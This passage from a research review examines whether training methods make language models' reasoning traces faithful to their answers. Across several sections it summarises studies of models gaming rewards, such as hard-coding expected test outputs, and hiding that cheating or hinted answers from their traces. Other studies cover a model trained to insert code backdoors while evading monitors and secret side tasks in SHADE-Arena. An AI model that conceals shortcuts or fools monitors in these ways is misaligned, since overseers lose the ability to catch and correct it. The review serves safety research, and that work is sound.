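| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the traces and reached 50–63% with the larger sets. On the grid task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation.

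This experiment comes closest so far to testing whether training on outside traces separates a model's reasoning from its answers. Training on another model's traces made the answers depend more on the reasoning, so outside traces don't necessarily cause separation and can help prevent it.

However, the researchers avoided pairing a new trace with an old answer, the practice that williawa warned about. They trained the model only on the text of the trace, with the loss −log p(t|q), so no answer in the training data could contradict the trace. In the toy model, this kind of SFT puts no direct pressure on the choice between the two routes. It improves the text that the model writes, and reinforcement learning can then reward the model for using that text.

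The traces were also unusually suitable because o3-mini had instructions to include intermediate steps, which an editor polishing a trace often removes. The researchers chose tasks with scores near zero, so the scores could hardly fall. The experiment can't show what the same traces would do to a model that already depended on its reasoning.

It also has no comparison with traces that Qwen wrote itself. Two examples are too few to teach a model much about a task, so they may mainly have prompted Qwen to write down each intermediate result, which it could already do. If so, Qwen's own traces in the same layout might have worked just as well. Testing this would require Qwen's own step-by-step traces for the same puzzles.

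### Rewarding dependence without a teacher

Yu and colleagues also raised both scores with no outside traces, by adding CIR or SR to the reward:

reward = correctness + β · CIR, or reward = correctness + α · SR

To save computation, they measured CIR at only ten points in each trace. A weight of 1 worked best for either score. Rewarding one score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The model wrote all of these traces itself, so on-policy training can increase dependence if the reward measures it. (The SR version still needs another model to read the traces, and is therefore close to rewarding a trace for how it looks.)

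A model might raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also deleted paraphrases of the question and calculated a stricter score. This score rose too.

Some of the published examples show other ways a model can score well without reasoning well. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward wrote two long lists of apparently arbitrary numbers, then answered 557. If it copied 557 from the end of its trace, its answer depended on the trace, and CIR would be high because nothing earlier had made 557 likely. The model trained with the SR reward counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

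The correctness reward should discourage such traces on tasks the model can answer correctly. It can have little effect on tasks where the model almost never succeeds, and the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy on those tasks either.

### Training on answers with no reasoning

Training a model only on answers might also weaken the link between its traces and its answers, since it practises answering directly. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early test of this in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical and common-sense questions, using only the answers as targets. They then asked each model to reason step by step and applied Lanham and colleagues' tests.

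After training on one of the medical sets or on the common-sense questions, Llama more often kept its answer when the researchers cut its trace short or replaced part of it with filler. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. Llama's answers stayed more dependent on its traces after training on school mathematics, the only set with worked solutions, but mathematics also needs written steps more than the other subjects do.

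Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found a similar problem in chess and a kind of data that seemed to avoid it. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the output of a chess engine. The Best Move data had only the engine's preferred move as the target, while the Best Line data had the next four to six moves by the two players, followed by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. Neither explained the moves in words, but the largest runs mixed in smaller amounts of other material, including reasoning traces by Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering chess questions.

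| Measure | Best Move data | Best Line data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves when asked for a move, after reinforcement learning | 98% | 93% |
| Best of five moves chosen, after reinforcement learning | 60% | 57% |
| Legal moves among those in the trace, before → after | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Reasoning quality out of 10, before → after | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated 400 traces for efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness, which here means that the move fits the reasoning. The quality scores in the table are averages of the three ratings. The paper also charts faithfulness separately. The Best Move model's faithfulness ratings fell during reinforcement learning, while the Best Line model's largely held steady. Two of the paper's authors also rated samples without knowing which model had written them. Their faithfulness ratings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43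 with those of gpt-oss-120b, so the automatic ratings are only a rough guide.

In one trace that got the lowest faithfulness rating, the Best Move model considered moving its king to f2 and bringing its rooks into play, then moved a pawn it had never mentioned from b2 to b3. Such mismatches became common even though the model was playing better and its traces included fewer illegal moves. The judge only read the traces, and nobody altered them to see whether the move would change. Still, when the model argues for one move in its trace and plays another, that argument probably didn't produce the move.

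One explanation, based on the toy model, is that Best Move data strengthens the direct route from the position to the move. It can't be the whole explanation, because every example in the Best Line data also begins with the best move. Training on Best Line data gives the model practice in writing out what happens next, which may help it produce reasoning that leads to a good move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model learns how positions develop and how to evaluate them. The number of examples could also matter. Best Move targets are about four tokens long, so the same amount of training text covers many more positions and gives the model more practice at choosing moves immediately.

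The contrast between the two kinds of data depends on the amount of training. In smaller runs with a quarter as much fine-tuning text, reasoning quality fell with both kinds. With Best Line data, it fell from 4.2 to 2.4 when the data was used alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 when the data was mixed with other material. In another large run, the researchers trained the model on Best Move data and then on Best Line data. This model had the best results overall, and its reasoning quality fell only from 5.1 to 4.8, so any harm from training on single moves may be reversible.

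*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without reasoning traces more directly, using mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2-3B on the same 43,500 problems. Some copies learned to write only the final solution, and others learned to write a long reasoning trace from a public collection. All the copies then had reinforcement learning under poor conditions: one version used only eight problems, another had 70% of the reference answers wrong, and a third rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often.

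A language model judged whether each trace had the information needed to justify its answer and was consistent with it. Copies trained on traces passed this test more often than copies trained on solutions alone. They also improved more on new problems, especially those first given extra training on mathematical text. Llama's standard instruction-tuned version quickly learned to answer the eight training problems correctly, but its reasoning often didn't support its answers. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it had memorised them.

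As in the chess experiment, a judge checked whether the trace agreed with the answer, and a model can achieve that by writing a trace to fit an answer it already has. The experiment also doesn't compare outside traces with the model's own. It does suggest that a model trained on solutions alone can produce reasoning that doesn't support its answers, and that training on outside traces can reduce this problem.

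### Reasoning that disappears or stops mattering

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can also make a model stop writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The reward depended on the prediction and the format of the response. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but kept earning the reward. When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer.

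Fine-tuning the model on outside reasoning first worked better. One version used a small set of explanations that a language model had extracted from published papers, and another used reasoning traces from GPT-5. Both versions continued to produce coherent reasoning during reinforcement learning, but this also depended on the algorithm. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that weights the outputs differently, the traces shrank to superficial reasons even after fine-tuning on the explanations from papers. For example, a trace might include the claim that one idea was better because it was more recent, although neither description included a date.

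| Training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SFT on the answer alone | 77.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7% |
| Explanations from papers, then reinforcement learning | 71.4% |
| Explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 traces, then reinforcement learning | 68.9% |

A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Coherent reasoning gave no advantage on this test, and the model did best when it was trained to give only the answer. Mule and colleagues judged the traces by reading them and did not test whether altering them changed the predictions. Their results show that training on outside traces can preserve readable reasoning, but the model may have used that reasoning no more than it used the repeated sentences.

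A model can keep writing a trace that no longer affects the reward. The loan model trained by Arditi and colleagues continued to write about each application, but it made mostly the same decisions when the researchers had it answer without a trace. Its written reasoning seems to have been left over from earlier in training.

This can happen because the reward applies to the whole output, including any useless reasoning before a rewarded decision. Later training removes that reasoning only if it lowers the reward or the developer penalises length.

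If the rule is to approve Canadian applicants, traces that mention nationality may at first get more reward, because writing that the applicant is Canadian makes the model more likely to approve the loan. Once the model has learned to apply the rule internally, mentioning nationality no longer increases the reward, and the model may go on mentioning it only as often as it did at that point. The final rate would depend on whether the model learned to state the rule before it learned to apply it without stating it.

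Disclosure could fall below its starting level if the rule is counterintuitive. For example, the reward might favour approving applicants with a negative net income. A trace that discusses income will usually support rejecting them, so it will tend to earn a lower reward than a trace that discusses something else. The model would then learn not to mention income, even though income determines its decisions.

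The test with no trace shows that the loan model did not need its reasoning to answer. As in the CASE experiments, the model's answers may still have depended on the reasoning when it was present.

### Disclosure under reinforcement learning

This account may also explain a plateau that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025. They expected that rewarding a model for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems would make it rely more on its trace, and so mention hints more often. They tested this on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

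The rate at which the model disclosed hints first rose, relative to its starting rate, by 63% on MMLU exam questions and 41% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training brought no further improvement. A hint gives the model an answer it can use without working anything out, so learning to rely on the reasoning trace for hard problems does not necessarily make the model write down the hint.

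In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong option instead. The model wrote all of these reasoning traces itself, so training on its own outputs did not ensure that it mentioned the hint.

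Models can also become less likely to disclose their use of hints during ordinary training on mathematics. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. The longer the model had trained, the less often it acknowledged the hints it followed. The researchers trained another copy the same way, except that only computations at the token positions of the reasoning trace could directly change the weights. This copy was just as accurate and followed wrong hints about as often, but it continued to acknowledge them explicitly at a stable rate.

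The same experiment also used a looser measure that counts indirect mentions of the hint, and the modified copy scored about 90% on it. In the paper's arithmetic experiment, a trace only has to include the hint's value to count. If the same rule applies here, the measure would also count a trace that simply states the hinted answer. The rate of explicit acknowledgment is therefore better evidence.

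The paper also trained Gemma models to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the traces almost never included the table, even when the final program did. With the modified update, the models still cheated, but the traces included the table much more often, so a supervisor could have caught the cheating by reading them.

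These experiments improved disclosure, but models that disclose more don't always depend more on their reasoning. The researchers compared two released models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Yet blocking access to the reasoning trace changed the distilled model's answer probabilities more than Qwen3-8B's. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats this as a flaw in the blocking test. It could also be a real difference between the models, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the same combination of strong dependence and weaker disclosure in other models distilled from R1.

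## Experiments that edit traces before training on them

An editor who wants to add a missing reason to a trace first has to experiment on the model to find that reason. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) builds a training method around such experiments. Hase and Potts asked a model each question with and without a hint, rewrote its traces to match what they found, and trained it on the rewritten traces. Disclosure rose sharply, even though they paired those traces with the model's old answers, a practice williawa had warned about.

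### Adding the missing reason

The method takes two-option questions and adds a cue to each, such as a professor's opinion, a tick beside one option or a made-up answer key. The model answers each question with the cue and again without it. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the training cues changed its answer on 35% of MMLU exam questions.

A second model, the simulator, then reads the trace and answer from the version with the cue and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the trace after seeing both versions of the question, with their traces and answers. When the cue changed the answer, the copy is told to begin with the reasoning the model gave without the cue, then name the cue as the reason for switching, and finish with the answer the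 model gave with the cue. When the cue made no difference, the copy has to state that in the new trace instead. The simulator checks each rewrite, and the copy gets up to ten attempts.

For the tungsten question, a rewritten trace might read "Tungsten is element 76 and carbon is element 6, so I would answer 82. But the professor thinks it is 80, so I will change my answer to 80."

Training makes the faithful traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable:

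L = −R · log p(t⁺,a⁺|q) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(t⁻,a⁻|q))

Here t⁺ is a faithful trace, t⁻ is an unfaithful one, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the answers that follow them. The weight R is larger when reading the trace changed whether the simulator predicted correctly. Hase and Potts also trained on the model's ordinary outputs for questions without cues, to keep those answers stable. They repeated the process for up to six rounds, rerunning the experiments on the newly trained model each time.

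They measured success with a score that combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If cues change 35% of the answers, a simulator that always predicts no change is right 65% of the time, but its score is 0.

The score rose by 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other question sets covering logical entailment, ethics and law. On the entailment questions, the simulator detected 87% of the influenced answers after training, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. The model's accuracy usually changed by only a point or two.

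Hase and Potts also ran reinforcement learning with the same reward, sampling eight traces per question and rewriting none. Rewriting brought the score to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues new to both models, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting barely changed it. Reinforcement learning was probably slower because it can only reinforce admissions that the model already makes, which were rare at first, while an editor can supply one for almost every question.

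The results were similar whether the untrained copy or the simulator rewrote the traces. Both rewriters had access to the answers the model gave without the cue, but the model in training did not. That access seems to have mattered more than the choice of rewriter.

### Disclosing an influence or just mentioning the cue

A model could raise its score without any insight into its own reasons by learning to blame the cue whenever its answer matched the cue. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right without a cue, cues change 35% of its answers, and 80% of cues favour the wrong option, as they did in these experiments. On 100 questions, the model would have agreed with the cue anyway on 26, so the rule would produce false alarms on 26 of the 65 uninfluenced answers, or 40%. A false-alarm rate below 3% suggests that the model had learned something more selective.

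The improvement also carried over to new subjects, but not to cues that argue against an option. The table shows the score before and after training. The first two rows are for Qwen3-235B, and the last three are for a smaller OpenAI model trained only on MMLU questions.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cues for an option, exam questions | 34% | 72% |
| Cues against an option, exam questions | 53% | 57% |
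| School science questions | 55% | 90% |
| Everyday ethics questions | 36% | 64% |
| Medical exam questions | 25% | 72% |

Hase and Potts trained a model on four cues against an option, such as a comment beside it marking it as incorrect. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but barely improved on new questions, even though these used the same four cues. If training had given it a general ability to report its reasons, whether a cue favored or opposed an option should not have mattered so much. Hase and Potts point out that language models have long had trouble with negation, which may be part of the explanation.

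Training also did little for influences that the model could not anticipate. In one experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second version of the question, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. In another version of the method, a language model altered the questions in more general ways. For example, one question asked whether a man with a backpack, looking at white objects on the ground, must be hiking, and the altered version put him on a mountain trail. Training made the model's answers to altered questions only about 2 points easier to predict. On two of the four question sets, this was because the answers had become more consistent, not because the traces were more informative. Training on cues didn't help with these general alterations, or vice versa.

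*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar problem with models trained to explain their behaviour after the fact. Their explanations helped weak simulators predict what the models would do on altered inputs, but misled strong simulators. The models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

So the model probably did learn to disclose one kind of influence, a visible suggestion in favour of an answer, but it may also have changed how it reaches answers. One physics question asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment marked the wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b stated that this option was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, noted that the comment seemed wrong, and followed the comment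 anyway. It may always have compared the two answers internally and now written the comparison down, or training on traces containing such comparisons may have taught it to make them. A reader could predict its behaviour from the trace in either case, but in the second, the trace became accurate partly because the computation changed to match it.

### Editing only the form

Other edits change the form of a trace but not the reasons it gives. In an April 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian used such edits to test how easily models learn to control the form of their reasoning. Current models are bad at controlling it and usually fail when the prompt tells them to avoid a certain word in their reasoning or to end it with a certain phrase.

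Four open-weight models first solved problems with no instructions about form. Simple code then edited their traces by putting them in capitals, deleting the commas, wrapping the text in a data format or adding a disclaimer at the end. GPT-4.1 did the two harder edits, translating traces and shortening them to fit a word limit. Nishimura-Gasparian then added the matching instruction to each prompt, so that in the training data the model appeared to have followed it.

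After SFT on 240 of these examples, the models' average compliance with a separate set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Both the training and test sets included an instruction to write in capitals, but leaving it out of the test only reduced the gain from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Training on 240 examples is unlikely to have taught a new skill, and Nishimura-Gasparian concludes that the models already had some control that they weren't using.

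This control implies little about how a model reaches its answers. A trace in capitals has the same steps and reasons as the original, and it supports the answer just as well. These edits are therefore close to the careful paraphrase that could isolate the effect of an outside editor. However, the experiment measured compliance and accuracy, not dependence or disclosure. The prompts also specified the edited form, whereas ordinary edited traces give the model no explanation for the changes. The form sometimes replaced the reasoning. For example, when the prompt required the word "meow" between all the other words, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b complied but did no coherent reasoning.

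The safety concern is that a model that can keep a word out of its trace might also be able to keep out a hint or a plan to cheat. Word suppression was among the skills that improved most, but Nishimura-Gasparian had not shown that the traces became harder to monitor. The effect on monitoring may depend on the type of control. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that models better at adding or restyling text mostly had traces that were easier to monitor, while models better at suppressing text sometimes had traces that were harder to monitor.

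Developers are unlikely to train for this kind of control on purpose, but they might increase it by accident. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), training a model to write shorter traces raised its compliance from 3.2% to about 6%, after correcting for shorter traces having fewer chances to break a rule. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that compliance rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI did not seem sure why.

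### Keeping the steps that change the answer

Researchers have also tried directly to make models' answers depend more on their stated reasoning, by training them on traces whose steps affect the answer. In an early attempt, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) scored models' own traces with a truncation test and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring ones. On a set of logic questions, this raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.40 to 0.51. Fine-tuning on all of its traces raised the score to 0.49, so selecting the most faithful ones added only 0.02. Neither approach helped on algebra problems. When Llama-3-8B became more faithful on questions about common misconceptions, its accuracy fell by about 20%.

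In *FRIT*, Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) repaired traces one step at a time. They replaced a step with an unrelated fact written in the same style, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. If it did, they kept the original step. Otherwise, the model rewrote that step and everything after it until it reached its original answer again, and the researchers repeated the test. They then used preference training to favour the repaired trace over a copy of the original with one step replaced by an irrelevant fact. The model therefore learned to imitate only text it had written, and the outside text appeared only in examples it learned to avoid.

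The share of steps that affected the answer rose in all six combinations of model and question set, but by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for Mistral-7B on school mathematics, was clearly bigger than the variation between runs. That model's accuracy also rose by 7.6 points, to 42.6%. The effect may have been small partly because the rejected traces were too easy to recognise. A model can learn to avoid a stray fact about geography in the middle of a sum without making its answers depend more on the other steps.

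Swaroop and colleagues also describe a problem they call faithfulness drift. Whether a trace is faithful depends on the model's current weights, so training can make the labels out of date. They dealt with this by generating new traces before each of their three rounds. Edited traces have the same problem, because a reason an editor correctly adds may no longer be the model's reason after training.

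A model can also improve on one test of dependence without improving on others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several traces per question from three small models and ranked the traces by a single faithfulness test. They then trained the models, using either SFT on the top-ranked trace or preference training on the best and worst traces, and ran the other tests on the trained models.

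The table shows their results for Llama 3.1-8B on science questions after preference training. For the first three tests, the score is the average drop in the answer's probability when the researchers damage the trace, so higher is better. For the paraphrase test, 0 is best, because rewording a trace shouldn't affect the answer.

| Test used to choose the traces | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Filler | Paraphrase |
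|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Across all the models, training for one of these four tests improved the result on another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If training had no effect, about 36 would improve by chance. The clearest conflict was that training for the inserted-mistakes test worsened the result on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model that reacts more to errors also reacts more to harmless changes in wording.

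Gains spread more reliably to other tests when Sun and colleagues ranked traces with the test by Tutek and colleagues, which erases a step's content from the model's weights. Training on traces ranked this way improved scores on the text-based tests in 24 of 30 cases for the science questions and 23 of 25 for the logic questions. Preference training worked better than SFT, with an average gain of 0.020 against 0.013, but both gains are small on a scale from −1 to 1. Selecting a model's own traces by how much its answers depend on them can therefore help a little, especially when training also includes examples of what to avoid. The experiment didn't include hint tests, so it doesn't show whether this training affects disclosure.

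### Mentioning a hint and using it

A trace can mention a hint even when the model takes the hinted answer directly from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates mentioning the hint from copying it in an experiment that changes the training updates but not the traces. A small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what it would get by copying the guess, and its traces seldom included the guess.

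To find out where the answer came from, the researchers changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the model's answer probabilities. They combined the two shifts into one number:

(shift from trace − shift from prompt) ÷ (shift from trace + shift from prompt)

If changing the trace causes a shift of 0.2 and changing the prompt causes a shift of 0.6, the result is −0.5, meaning the answer comes mostly from the prompt. This number became increasingly negative under ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed near or above zero under three modified training methods. One blocked the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during each update, another blocked only the learning signal along those connections, and the third let only the trace's token positions change the weights directly. All three also made the traces include the guess much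 more often, so mentioning the hint and using it through the trace increased together.

The methods worked better in some settings than in others. When Gemma models learned to cheat at repairing programs, the method that blocked only the learning signal left the cheating as hidden as ordinary training did. Updating the weights only from positions in the trace gave the most stable improvement.

The same test would suit the models that Hase and Potts trained, since their score measures only whether a reader can predict the answer. Their rewritten traces argue for one option and then switch to another because of the cue. If a researcher deleted the sentence about switching and the model still gave the cued answer, the model would be taking that answer from the prompt. Its admission would be accurate, but the model would not be using it to reach the answer.

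Training only the answer that follows an edited trace, as Wang and colleagues did in CASE, can also make the answer depend more on the trace. Across three models and four question sets, the full CASE method improved faithfulness by an average of 37% relative to the strongest competing methods. That figure includes the effect of blocking the answer's access to the question at test time. *VeriSpoof* (2026) applies the idea to a model that detects synthetic speech. In 20% of the examples with written reasoning, it reverses the statement about whether the recording has a synthetic segment, then trains only the verdict that follows.

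### Models that edit their own traces

The model being trained can also edit its own traces. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, by Yao, Huang and colleagues, adds an editing step to reinforcement learning. The model first writes half the usual number of responses to a question. If they are all correct, it rewrites their reasoning to be more organised, coherent and accurate, then answers the question again after each rewritten trace. When every answer is correct, only the rewritten versions earn a reward. If any of the first responses is wrong, training continues as normal.

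For Qwen3-8B, this cut the average response length by 46% and raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.8%. A language model judged the traces for problems such as repetition and skipped steps, and its rating rose from 72.1 to 79.3 out of 100.

These edits reword the reasoning and remove parts of it, and the model then produces a new answer after reading the edited trace. This avoids pairing a new trace with an old answer, so a rewrite that led the model to a wrong answer would not earn the reward. But Yao and colleagues rewrite traces only for questions the model always gets right, which it could often answer without a trace. On those questions, an edit could remove a step the model had been using without making the answer wrong. Their main results cover accuracy, length and the judge's ratings, which would not show whether the answers had come to depend less on the trace.

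## What happens when a model's own traces are selected for how they look

A developer can make a model's traces disclose less without editing them, by choosing which ones to train on. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on what a trace discloses. If the selection rule also scores the trace, training can remove the model's admissions of a behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

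### Dropping every admission

Suppose a developer has a model attempt a programming task 100 times. In 50 attempts the model solves the problem, and in the other 50 it takes a shortcut, such as hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect. Of those 50 shortcut traces, 40 mention the shortcut. The developer wants a model that doesn't cheat, so they drop those 40 and fine-tune the model on the remaining 60. Ten of the 60 still use the shortcut without mentioning it.

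The new model will probably cheat less. But someone reading the old model's traces could have caught 80% of its cheating, and the only cheating left in the new training data is the kind a reader would miss. A second round of the same filter might find nothing to remove, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the cheating has stopped.

Suppose the filter had instead checked the programs and removed half of the shortcuts, regardless of what was in the traces. That would leave 25 shortcuts among 75 samples. The training data would contain more shortcuts, but 20 of the 25 would be disclosed in the traces, so only one sample in 15 would have a shortcut that its trace doesn't mention.

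In general, if a share s of the samples use the shortcut and the model admits a fraction a of those, dropping the admissions leaves this share of silent shortcuts:

s(1 − a) / (1 − s·a)

With s = 0.5, the result is 1% for a model that admits 99% of its shortcuts and 44% for one that admits 20%, so the filter works best on a model that already admits most of its shortcuts.

The outlook is worse if cheating also makes a sample more likely to pass the tests. Suppose shortcuts always pass, honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and the developer keeps only samples that pass and contain no admission. The first round keeps 20 honest samples and 10 silent shortcuts, so cheating falls from 50% to 33%. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, cheating then rises to 56% in the second round and 76% in the third, with no admissions in any round. Without the rule against admissions, cheating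 would reach 71% in the first round, but the model would still admit 80% of it.

### Penalising bad intentions in the trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why traces can be revealing when training rewards only outcomes. Such training affects the trace only through how the trace contributes to a rewarded answer, so the trace may include things that training penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. A developer who also penalises them in the trace loses this advantage.

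In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making tests pass without writing the required function, and used a monitor to penalise signs of cheating in its trace. Some of the cheating continued, but the model stopped making it obvious in its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post that argues for cautious use of such training, treats this result as the main evidence of its danger.

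The post also recounts Josh Levy's objection that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. Baker and colleagues chose this restriction to study pressure on the trace alone, but it meant that the model could avoid the penalty just by hiding its intention. If the monitor had also seen the code, honest work might have been easier to learn than concealment.

An Anthropic experiment described in the same post gives this objection only partial support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors into code while evading monitors. When a single monitor saw both the reasoning and the code, the model learned to argue in its trace that the backdoor was harmless, so showing the monitor the code was not enough to prevent deception. Adding a second monitor that saw only the code made deception harder, because the model could no longer use its reasoning to insert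 more backdoors without alerting the first monitor.

Kaufmann and colleagues offer a more general way to predict when rewarding or penalizing the trace does harm. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the trace, and classify the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. In their experiments, training with conflicting rewards made traces harder to monitor. For example, a reward for passing tests conflicts with a penalty for mentioning a shortcut if the shortcut is the easiest way to pass. A reward for writing in plain English probably conflicts with neither, which suggests that some ways of judging a trace's appearance are much safer than others.

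### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies tried to keep the trace out of their reward signals but found in 2026 that they had not fully succeeded. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases this code included preference models, which score how good a response looks. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

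Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure changed the model's reasoning much, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test of the second ability, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long traces, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Two of the earlier models had the same error, so the exposure doesn't obviously explain the rise. Separating the error's effect from that of greater general ability would require a copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

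Anthropic also ran a paraphrase test on mathematics problems, and the model's performance did not drop. But a trace that omits a shortcut would also pass this test, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the model discloses the shortcuts it uses.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic mainly for letting the problem recur. Redwood pointed to a much smaller earlier error that had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of training. It thought that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. A sample of that size would include at least one exposed trace more than 99.9% of the time at a rate of 8%, but only about 1% of the time at 0.01%. Redwood also suggested an automatic check of whether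 the reward changes when only the trace is changed.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of exposure, scanned its past training runs and found some cases. The affected grader, a language model that helps set the reward, had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

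OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial, for two main reasons described in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' scores on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the exposure and found the same monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

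Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It objected that neither measurement could detect a small, targeted effect. OpenAI had compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and judged the difference against the normal disagreement between graders with slightly different prompts. If that disagreement were 3%, a 1% effect from seeing the trace could go unnoticed.

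For example, suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 per million across the whole run, and the grader marked down only those. (Redwood's per-million figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning on every other subject stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change. Redwood put the chance of something like this at around 3%.

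A tiny fraction of a large training run can still be a lot of training. Redwood guessed that the run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If access to the trace changed 1% of the affected grades, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than most published experiments on how quickly such training harms monitoring have used. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and all but one exposed more samples than the training of any of its released models had. Redwood found them convincing for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but rare statements about bad intentions might respond to training at a different speed.

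If a model had learned only to leave out such statements, its traces would probably still reveal a harmful action as it happened, because the model would have to plan the action somewhere. Redwood therefore thought the exposure did more to hide evidence of the model's goals than to keep people from catching its actions. In its article on Anthropic, it likewise guessed that pressure on the trace mostly changes whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write down. An admission is usually such a thought, since a model can take a shortcut without admitting it. Selection for appearance could therefore lower disclosure while leaving dependence almost unchanged.

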